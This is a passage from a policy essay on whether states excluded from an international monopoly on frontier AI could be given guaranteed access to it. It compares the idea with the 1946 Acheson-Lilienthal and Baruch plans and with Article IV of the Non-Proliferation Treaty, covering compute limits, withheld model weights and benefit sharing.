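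Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure is close to the low end. At the 60-fold rate, a job that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about twenty months. Forethought mentions a hundred-thousand-fold improvement within a year as an example of what an intelligence explosion might bring. That would reduce the same job to 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen H100 chips. This is an extreme case, but even slower progress is hard to police. Inspectors can count chips and deny people access to them, but they can't reliably track or withhold a better training method, which somebody could explain in an email.

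### What the consortium would withhold, and what that would cost

The consortium would therefore have to withhold the weights of its best models and keep users from getting much help with frontier AI research, either by blocking requests for it or by supplying weaker models.

Blocking is difficult because AI research consists largely of programming, statistics and preparing data. The code that trains a forbidden general model looks much like the code for the scan-reading system that Ruritania is allowed to train. Scher and colleagues want their proposed research restrictions to stop more capable general models but still allow specialised ones. A committee that knows a project's purpose can apply such a rule to the whole project, but an automatic filter has to apply it to forty lines of code. A strict filter will stop a good deal of legitimate work, while a lenient one will let a patient user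 divide a forbidden project into pieces that look harmless.

The consortium would catch some of this by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, but it would have to inspect what Ruritania's ministries and companies are doing. Barnett mentions a more private alternative, in which inspectors verify only that chips are running approved models. That works only if the approved models are too weak to do harm, and the inspections would have to cover even small clusters.

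Testers would then have to decide which models are weak enough to release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out that they don't yet know how to make valid, reliable and comprehensive tests. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, although one that passes may not be dangerous in practice. The consortium could therefore release models that fail tests of AI research skills and withhold those that pass.

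At first, the models Ruritania can use might be only a generation or two behind the consortium's. But the capability level at which a model becomes useful for AI research doesn't rise just because the consortium's models improve, and better algorithms might even lower it. Under a permanent monopoly, Ruritania's models could stay below that level permanently while the consortium's keep improving. The gap would probably be widest in programming, mathematics and science, since AI research draws on all of them.

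How much a ceiling on capability would matter depends on the user. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that many companies found in 2026 that they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, and increasingly used cheap open models from China for some of them. Ruritania's tax office and call centres might be barely affected by a ceiling. Some customers objected to the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, a powerful model that Anthropic released in June, but they could switch to another provider.

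The loss can be large in security work. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in testing the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A state without approval has to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems, and those others may be hostile. Such restrictions fall hardest on software firms, universities and security agencies, whose staff Ruritania would need if the monopoly ever collapsed.

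A sealed server might avoid part of the trade-off. The consortium would put a strong model inside tamper-resistant hardware in Ruritania, where local users could run it but not copy or retrain it, and they would not immediately lose access in a diplomatic quarrel. But attackers can sometimes recover data from a chip by measuring its physical behaviour, and Barnett warns that people who control the hardware can extract weights much more easily than outsiders can. The model would also have to refuse requests for AI research even though no one would be monitoring its use. If the model could do such research alone, relying on the seal would be a very large risk for the consortium.

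### Objections to sharing at all

Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit sharing and offer some replies. A monopoly weakens a couple of them and makes others worse.

The argument that sharing is redundant, because useful technology spreads anyway, depends on competition to keep prices low and open models available. The monopoly would end that competition at the frontier. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and the price of using leading models has been falling, but Dennis and colleagues argue that costs still mount up for poorer users. At early 2025 prices, moderate monthly use of one advanced model cost about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly income per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Use also follows income. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what its working-age population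 would predict, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times.

Sharing may also be intractable, because somebody has to pay for it and no court can make a state pay. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. One reply is to begin with cheap, low-risk help such as reliable internet connections, which about a third of humanity still lacks. Another is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that companies promise a share of any enormous future profits while the promise still costs them little. OpenAI's experience with that idea isn't encouraging. It started with a cap on investors' returns and was to pass the excess to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon the arrangement to attract more investment.

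The objection to sharing is that more people could misuse powerful systems and more developers could join a hasty race. The monopoly prevents the race as long as the ban holds. To limit misuse, Dennis and colleagues suggest controlled API access, checks on what cloud customers run and possibly controls built into chips. These precautions are reasonable, but each gives the supplier another way to cut off service.

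Geopolitical limits are harder to address. States have most reason to hoard AI when it matters most to their power, so promises made in calm times may fail just when Ruritania needs them. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing systems without their military capabilities, but concede that this would be difficult and could make the systems much less valuable. As an example of sharing between rivals, they note that the United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit is bad for everyone. By the same logic, Ruritania could count on tools for detecting epidemics, since an outbreak there would threaten its suppliers too. It would have less reason to count on a model that made its industries more competitive than its suppliers'.

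The last objection is coercion. Besides exploiting dependence, powerful states could restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. A development monopoly comes close to this, because the ban creates much of the scarcity that guaranteed access is supposed to relieve. Dennis and colleagues call for commitment and accountability mechanisms and want recipients to help design the arrangement. They don't say what would happen to a supplier that broke its commitments, and helping to design the arrangement wouldn't give Ruritania a way to punish one.

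Ruritania might do better to ask at the start for the weights of an older model that fails tests of AI research, and for enough chips to run it for essential services. A hundred chips could run a dozen copies at eight chips each. If Ruritania misused the chips for training, it would need almost four months to reach even MAGIC's limit. This reserve would be worse than the current service and would need regular replacement, but Ruritania's hospitals could fall back on it in a dispute.

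## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed that one international body carry out all the dangerous work on atomic energy, while states kept the safe work. The plan is the nearest precedent for a monopoly on frontier AI development, and its designers also considered what each state would have left if it collapsed.

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The United Nations had just set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. To help prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in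 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of supplying a bomb. Historians call this the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants assumed that the American monopoly on the bomb would end anyway, probably within five to twenty years. On that view, the United States would be giving up only a temporary lead. A country that expected to stay ahead in AI would have less reason to accept such a plan.

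### The line between dangerous and safe

Making a bomb takes raw materials, enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and a working weapon design. Barnard and colleagues classed an activity as dangerous if it provided any one of these, even to a state that lacked the other two. The plan therefore let only the Authority mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run reactors that made plutonium, or do research on atomic explosives.

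States could do all other research, use radioactive tracers in medicine and industry without limits, and run small research reactors under licence. The consultants also allowed them to have power reactors of up to a million kilowatts, though with more hesitation.

Those power reactors would run on "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority. To denature plutonium or uranium-235, the Authority would add another isotope of the same element, which spoils the material for bombs but leaves it useful in a reactor. Isotopes of one element are chemically alike, so removing the additive takes a plant similar to the wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought that a state that diverted one reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs. But the fuel had to come from the Authority's own reactors, so every kilowatt from nationally controlled reactors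 would require roughly another kilowatt from the Authority's.

Confidence in denaturing soon fell. In April the US State Department (1946) published a clarification by leading bomb-project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but that a state that already had such a plant would need only months. They added that some denatured materials would still explode, though much less powerfully. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

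*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, goes further and calls it technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium, since nobody can make a bomb from ordinary low-enriched reactor fuel without enriching it further. This protection lasts only while states have no enrichment plants, which is why later fuel schemes tried to persuade them not to build any.

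The consultants expected the line to move as knowledge grew, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. If a discovery made a licensed reactor dangerous, the state running it could lose the right to run it. They listed how to withdraw such rights as an unsolved problem. A falling compute limit would create the same problem for Ruritania, although the 1946 line could also have moved in the states' favour.

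The line drawn in 1946 was much firmer than any limit on compute because it depended on uranium. No other natural material could sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants saw no sign that this would change. Even a brilliant new reactor design was useless without uranium, which had few other commercial uses. But AI chips already have many ordinary uses, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry than controlling AI chips would cause.

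### Ownership instead of inspection

Barnard and colleagues began with the idea that governments could keep their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs, and let inspectors check. They unanimously rejected this alternative to international ownership.

Peaceful and military programmes involve much the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner of a mine or reactor intended to do with its product. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation whatever its purpose, and other governments need not wait for proof of a bomb before they act.

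The consultants also doubted that an inspectorate could do its job. A single enrichment plant of the type at Oak Ridge would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to keep track of scientists, probably including students. Few good engineers would want such dreary work. An agency that did no research of its own would fall behind the people it was inspecting, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle it did not know. Each state would suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

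The point about expertise applies well to AI, since an inspector who had never trained a frontier model might not recognise a new way of training one. The point about mines applies less well, because a huge data centre outside the consortium would be as clear a warning as an illegal mine, but a small cluster would not.

Even under international ownership, the Authority would still have carried out inspections, including searching the world for hidden uranium mines. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a violation somewhere it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

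### Plants as insurance

The Authority's plants had to stand on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance", probably under a plan written into the Authority's charter. If one country seized the plants on its soil, others could take over those on theirs.

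This gave host states the ability to build bombs, which they had no right to do. Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing, but twelve months or less if it seized a plant. A host that the Authority had cheated, or that faced an aggressor after the Authority collapsed, could seize a reactor or separation plant on its own soil. Ruritania would have no such fallback under the published AI plans. Even a data centre on its soil would be little use for building AI without the model weights.

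The insurance also had a drawback, since it put every host country about a year from a bomb. To lengthen that time, Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to keep stocks of bomb material small and to denature or dilute them where practicable.

It is less clear how much the arrangement would have helped small countries. The consultants did not say which countries would host the plants, and distributing them to balance likely enemies could have left most of the world without one. A country without a plant would have had to hope that a friendly neighbour would protect it. The protection would also have taken years to take effect. The existing plants would have remained in the United States until the Authority had built others elsewhere, and the consultants assured their American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during that time.

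### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Baruch kept the Authority and the distribution of its plants but added punishments. States would agree on swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council could normally veto action against a state, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators of the atomic agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

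Zaidi and Dafoe see a "hidden U.S. veto" in this sequence. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have given up little and could have abandoned the process with little loss. Baruch made the sequence stricter, but it had already favoured the United States in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which also made control of raw materials the Authority's first task. Acheson noted in his covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

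Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would remain. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that bans on particular weapons had a poor record. His examples included dum-dum bullets and the 1925 protocol against gas, whose major signatories had continued to research gas, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July.

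Gromyko rejected the American plan outright in July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the United States commanded the majority. The Commission's final vote showed that the objection had some force. Ruritania could be a full member of an AI consortium and still gain little from its vote if it expected to be outvoted every time.

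The Soviet Union did change its position on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov denounced the American plan in October as a device for preserving a monopoly. Less than two weeks later, Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. The proposal still fell well short of international ownership and kept the veto.

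At the end of December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the talks failed

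One explanation for the plan's failure is that each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it knew whether controls worked, while it was demobilising and Soviet troops remained in Europe. In a later debate record from the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegation offered to begin prohibition and control at the same time. The offer narrowed the disagreement over timing but did not produce a treaty, so timing was probably not the only obstacle.

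Others at the time blamed the veto clause. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately thought it unrealistic. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto had much strategic value, because the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war, and no UN vote could settle whether war would follow. If they are right, Baruch antagonised the Soviet Union over a rule that would hardly have made punishment more likely.

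Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. He had launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would keep his own bombs, so the American terms may still have played a part. Stalin's approval of inspection is weak evidence of a change of heart, since a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had warned a month earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose control altogether.

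The American government was not clearly committed to success either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and continued for propaganda, while the Soviet side also wanted publicity, as well as information about the American programme. They conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the episode about guaranteed access, since better terms for reactor fuel would hardly have swayed Stalin or Truman.

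The ten votes in favour are weak evidence that states without the bomb would have accepted the bargain, because voting for principles committed them to little. Britain voted for the plan although it had restarted its own bomb project after Hiroshima, and it tested a bomb in 1952. France also voted in favour and tested its first bomb in 1960.

### What the plan would have made good

The plan would have done most to replace two of the five things a builder has, income and skills. States could do research, make medical isotopes and run about half of any large atomic power industry. Their scientists could join the Authority, and outside experts could take part even in its dangerous work. Barnard and colleagues expected that there would eventually be no secrets about atomic energy. The 1946 plan could allow more openness than MAGIC could, because a physicist who knew everything about bombs still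 needed uranium to make one. However, states would have lost control of their uranium deposits, and the consultants left the question of compensation for later.

The supply of fuel would have been only moderately secure. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it out, and power reactors would need more from time to time. A state in a dispute could keep using the fuel already in its reactors, while API access can end at once. The consultants left prices and allocation open, and proposed no remedy for a state that the Authority refused to supply. But they expected atomic power mainly to supplement coal and oil, so most countries could have managed without it, whereas Ruritania's hospitals might not manage without AI.

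States would have needed the Authority's approval for their reactor designs. This would have been a modest loss, because electricity is the same whoever designs the reactor, whereas an AI model's answers depend on who trained it.

The plan would have given countries that hosted plants more bargaining power and uranium producers less. Baruch's rule on the veto would have taken from the five great powers a privilege that small states never had, so a small state might reasonably have welcomed it.

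Once the plan was fully carried out, no state, including the United States, would legally own a bomb or a plant that could supply one. That is more equal than Forethought's draft, which has an American majority. Until then, the United States would keep its bombs while other states handed over their mines. Baruch set no end date for this period and left its stages to the charter, so the other states would have had to wait for the United States to agree that the controls were good enough.

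## Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two decades after the talks on international ownership failed, governments adopted the arrangement Barnard and colleagues had rejected, in which states run their own nuclear industries and inspectors check them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 parties. Five of them may keep nuclear weapons. The rest have promised not to acquire any, and Article IV protects their freedom to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

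Non-nuclear states gave up much less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty than Ruritania would under an AI monopoly. People who want to trade AI benefits for restraint still often cite the treaty as proof that such a trade can work.

### What the non-nuclear states gave up and kept

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these states to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states make them. Article II forbids all other parties to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and Article III requires those parties to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, under a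 system called safeguards.

Under the first paragraph of Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination" and in conformity with Articles I and II. The wording implies that states already had this right, and the rest of the treaty cannot be read as taking it away. The treaty does not require a non-nuclear state to get permission to train physicists, mine uranium or design a reactor.

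Under the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and all have a right to take part in it. Those able to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses of nuclear energy, especially in states without nuclear weapons. This is a weak promise of supply because it contains no quantities, prices or dates, names no tribunal, and leaves each supplier to judge what is possible. A supplier that refused to sell a particular reactor could say it was facilitating exchange in other ways.

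A state that gets little help under the second paragraph of Article IV can still develop nuclear energy itself under the first. Ruritania would have only an equivalent of the second paragraph, so if the consortium's models didn't meet its needs, the AI treaty would forbid it to train a better one.

The NPT also makes these terms hard to take away. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it. Under Forethought's draft, by contrast, the founders could vote to abolish the equity reserved for outsiders. An NPT party can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

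Article V is a closer parallel to guaranteed access. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. A device that can dig a canal is also a bomb, so Article II bars non-nuclear states from building one for any purpose. Article V instead promises them the benefits of using such devices. An international body with adequate representation of those states would arrange the service, at a charge that was "as low as possible" and excluded research and development costs. Forethought's clause on API access is less specific about price.

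No non-nuclear state ever received the service. The explosions caused radioactive contamination and were hard to justify on cost, the two superpowers lost interest, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 prohibited peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests. The non-nuclear states lost little because the technique had few good uses. Still, Article V called for negotiations on the details "as soon as possible" after 1970, and the states waiting for them could not force the superpowers to finish.

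### How they won these terms

When the diplomacy began in the late 1950s, the kind of proliferation that mainly worried experts was the United States passing nuclear weapons to West Germany and other NATO allies, according to the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021). American forces were placing nuclear artillery in Europe for allied use while keeping custody of the warheads. A treaty against such transfers did not need to mention reactors, and the first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on peaceful uses.

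States without nuclear weapons feared that the treaty would make their civil nuclear industries fall behind. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts that included the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to exchanges of information, but did not require anyone to help. Mexico proposed that states able to contribute should have a "duty" to do so. The next joint draft, in January 1968, softened this to an obligation to cooperate. During the General Assembly's debate that spring, the non-nuclear states also secured an undertaking that parties would facilitate exchanges, which would now cover equipment and materials as well as information.

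They won other concessions too. Mexico pressed successfully for an article on peaceful explosions, which the August draft had mentioned only in its preamble. That draft would also have made the treaty permanent from the start. Italy and others objected, and the superpowers accepted an initial term of 25 years.

*Into the Bargain* (Hunt, 2013) argues that states without nuclear weapons played a large part in writing the treaty, contrary to accounts that attribute it to superpower dominance. These states did not get everything they wanted. Several governments wanted the treaty to require owners of nuclear technology to hand over information and materials. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, the negotiators rejected these proposals, and the final wording was ambiguous about what sharing the treaty required.

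### Whether the treaty was a trade

On the usual account, the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, start from this account in their model of technology races. They think civil nuclear help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons.

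Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*, review historical work that challenges the idea of a grand bargain. One of the historians, Dane Swango, argues that the United States conceded little by accepting Article IV, because it was already exporting civil nuclear technology and after 1968 continued to decide each case according to its wider interests. Gheorghe finds the argument compelling but wanted an account of Soviet thinking about Article IV. Gavin adds that it is unclear whether either superpower took its obligations to share technology and disarm very seriously.

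Article IV can still have value for the states that asked for it, even if Swango is right. A promise can benefit the recipient even when the giver sacrifices little to keep it, and the legal freedom to build did not depend on American generosity. But if the United States supplied reactors for its own reasons, its exports are poor evidence that a leading power will keep supplying when its interests change.

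The treaty's good record has other possible causes. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s; today nine have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. He credits security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring weapons. He describes the treaty in its early years as "akin to a white picket fence". Ukraine fits Stafford and Trager's argument poorly, since Robichaud describes it as trading away its Soviet weapons for economic and security assistance.

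If he is right, American protection did more than civilian reactors to persuade West Germany or Japan to accept not having nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent in Forethought's plan is the commitment not to use AI against any country's sovereignty. A consortium hoping to repeat the NPT's success might have to make that commitment credible before turning to API prices.

### Whether the right covers enrichment

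The machines that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so a state with a large enrichment plant has already done much of the work of making a weapon. Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and lawyers and governments disagree about whether it protects either.

On the broad reading, Article IV covers making nuclear fuel, because this is an ordinary part of producing nuclear energy and Article II forbids weapons, not every material that could go into one. The lawyer Daniel Joyner, summarising his book for Arms Control Wonk (2011), argues that the treaty's purposes of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use have equal weight, and that American officials were wrong to treat Article IV as a "loophole". The American record from 1968 supports his position. William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that enrichment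 for a peaceful programme would not break Article II as long as it was under safeguards.

Supporters of the narrow reading stress that the right applies only to peaceful purposes and "in conformity with Articles I and II". They argue that nobody could verify that a plant's purpose was peaceful if it could produce bomb material before inspectors could raise the alarm. They also point out that the negotiators rejected stronger wording on sharing technology. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said in 2013 that there was no inherent right to enrich.

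The broad reading fits the text better, and several non-nuclear parties enrich uranium openly. The rejected proposals mostly concerned what suppliers had to provide, not what a state may build for itself. The narrow reading responds to a real danger, since, as Robichaud says, a state can obey the treaty while coming very close to a bomb. The drafters left this danger in the treaty, which is a reason to change the rules, but it does not show that the rules already forbid a state from coming that close.

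Neither reading entitles a state to buy an enrichment plant, so suppliers can ask customers to give up enrichment as a condition of other sales. Cleary observes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that disputes over the treaty's meaning have not stopped American efforts of this kind, although the idea of a bargain has shaped offers such as assured fuel supplies.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted the condition in 2009. To get American help with its Barakah power plant, it promised in a cooperation agreement not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Non-proliferation experts call these terms the "gold standard" (i24NEWS, *Trump approves deal with Saudi Arabia allowing them to enrich uranium*). The agreement was with one supplier and for a limited term. It also guaranteed the UAE terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East,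 and allowed it to ask to renegotiate if a neighbour got a better deal.

Saudi Arabia has now obtained looser terms. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a roughly 30-year agreement in July, which would let the kingdom build American reactors and opens the way to enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment would first depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The agreement doesn't require Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Instead, a bilateral arrangement covers only the installations under the agreement.

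At the start of December 2026, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, although the Democrats, who had just won both chambers of Congress, could still make it difficult to carry out. President Trump had said after the signing that cooperation depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, which shows that a supplier may demand more than the signed text requires before it delivers.

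Saudi Arabia could hold out for better terms because it had alternatives. It had long said it could work with China or Russia instead, and Nephew (2020), in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, notes that the United States now accounts for relatively few new reactors. Saudi Arabia also still held the freedom it was bargaining over. Under a permanent AI monopoly, Ruritania would have given up the equivalent freedom at the start and would have no second supplier. It could, however, ask for a clause like the UAE's, entitling it to any better terms the consortium later gave another excluded state.

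### Whether civil help spreads weapons

The United States was offering nuclear help in exchange for restraint well before the NPT. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international oversight, which led to the creation of the IAEA. Under this policy, the United States also trained engineers and supplied equipment that could serve a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

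Fuhrmann argues in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that India was part of a pattern in which civil cooperation gives a country nuclear scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy, and these make its leaders more willing to start a weapons programme. His statistical analysis linked cooperation both to starting such a programme and to obtaining a bomb. His later article *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found the danger greatest among recipients that also faced security threats.

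The difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil nuclear agreements. Researchers can allow for a country's wealth and rivalries, but not for a secret intention. Few states have built bombs, so a handful of cases can also change the result. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, seven in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War and one afterwards. One of the ten later gave its weapons up.

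The kind of help probably matters more than the number of agreements. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, bomb material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In an exchange with Fuhrmann, Kroenig argued that ordinary civil help did not have this effect. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the IAEA's technical assistance and found a link between nuclear fuel cycle projects and the pursuit of weapons. This evidence suggests that a supplier can share isotopes for cancer treatment with little worry but should be careful about anything that teaches a state to make fuel.

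Civil assistance can also strengthen restraint. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny* (2020), argues that the United States used it to draw countries into the non-proliferation system. This is compatible with Fuhrmann's result, because a reactor sale can give the recipient useful skills and the supplier leverage over their use. The leverage depends on suppliers working together. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* attributes the decline in new nuclear states to the great powers' joint regulation of the market, and predicts more proliferation as power spreads among rivals who find it harder to cooperate.

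An AI consortium would be in a stronger position than any nuclear supplier because it would have no rival to undercut its conditions. But it would have more trouble separating safe help from sensitive help, because a capable general model can also assist with AI research.

### The decision to make the treaty permanent

Under the compromise of 1968, Article X required the parties to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not end the treaty at once, but a fixed period would have given the non-nuclear states another date on which to demand results. Indonesia and some others therefore wanted successive periods of 25 years.

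On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. The states that wanted this, including the nuclear-weapon states, had also accepted a package of commitments. Besides the extension, America's Best History lists decisions on reviewing the treaty's performance and banning nuclear tests, and a resolution on the Middle East. The parties agreed to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 and to pursue further cuts in nuclear arsenals. The resolution called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

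The extension took effect immediately, whereas the other commitments depended on what governments did afterwards. They finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not. The Middle East still has no such zone. The United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposal for a meeting on the zone, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The non-nuclear states could complain, but they could no longer withhold the extension.

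The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. He said a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this, and also objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

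Delegates had already cut a lot from the draft to try to reach agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had removed an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February. The NPT remains in force, and most of the conference's participants still supported it, but Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

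The AI monopoly would be permanent from the start, whereas the NPT was extended indefinitely only after 25 years. Ruritania would therefore have no later vote on extension that it could use to demand its promised compute. The NPT also lets a dissatisfied party leave, and a party that has used its freedom under Article IV may keep reactors, trained staff and even an enrichment plant when it does. An exit clause in the AI agreement would be worth less to Ruritania, because the ban would have eroded its ability to build frontier AI.

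### How far the comparison with AI holds

The best-known objection to using nuclear precedents for AI is that the two technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three differences. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China. Third, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

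AI's usefulness across the economy is the strongest of these points against a permanent monopoly. A country could sign the NPT and keep every civil use of nuclear technology, because nuclear power doesn't require nuclear weapons. An AI monopoly would forbid Ruritania to build the same kind of system that would run its ministries and design its medicines. Ruritania would be giving up control of a large part of its future economy, and would need a much larger promise in return than the one in Article IV.

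The lack of a controllable input is a problem for any ban, including a temporary one. AI's value also increases by degrees, which makes guaranteed access more useful, because a model two generations behind the best is still worth having, while half a bomb is not. But it also means the bargain would never be settled. A non-nuclear state knew in 1968 roughly what it was giving up, while Ruritania's loss would grow as its models fell further behind the consortium's.

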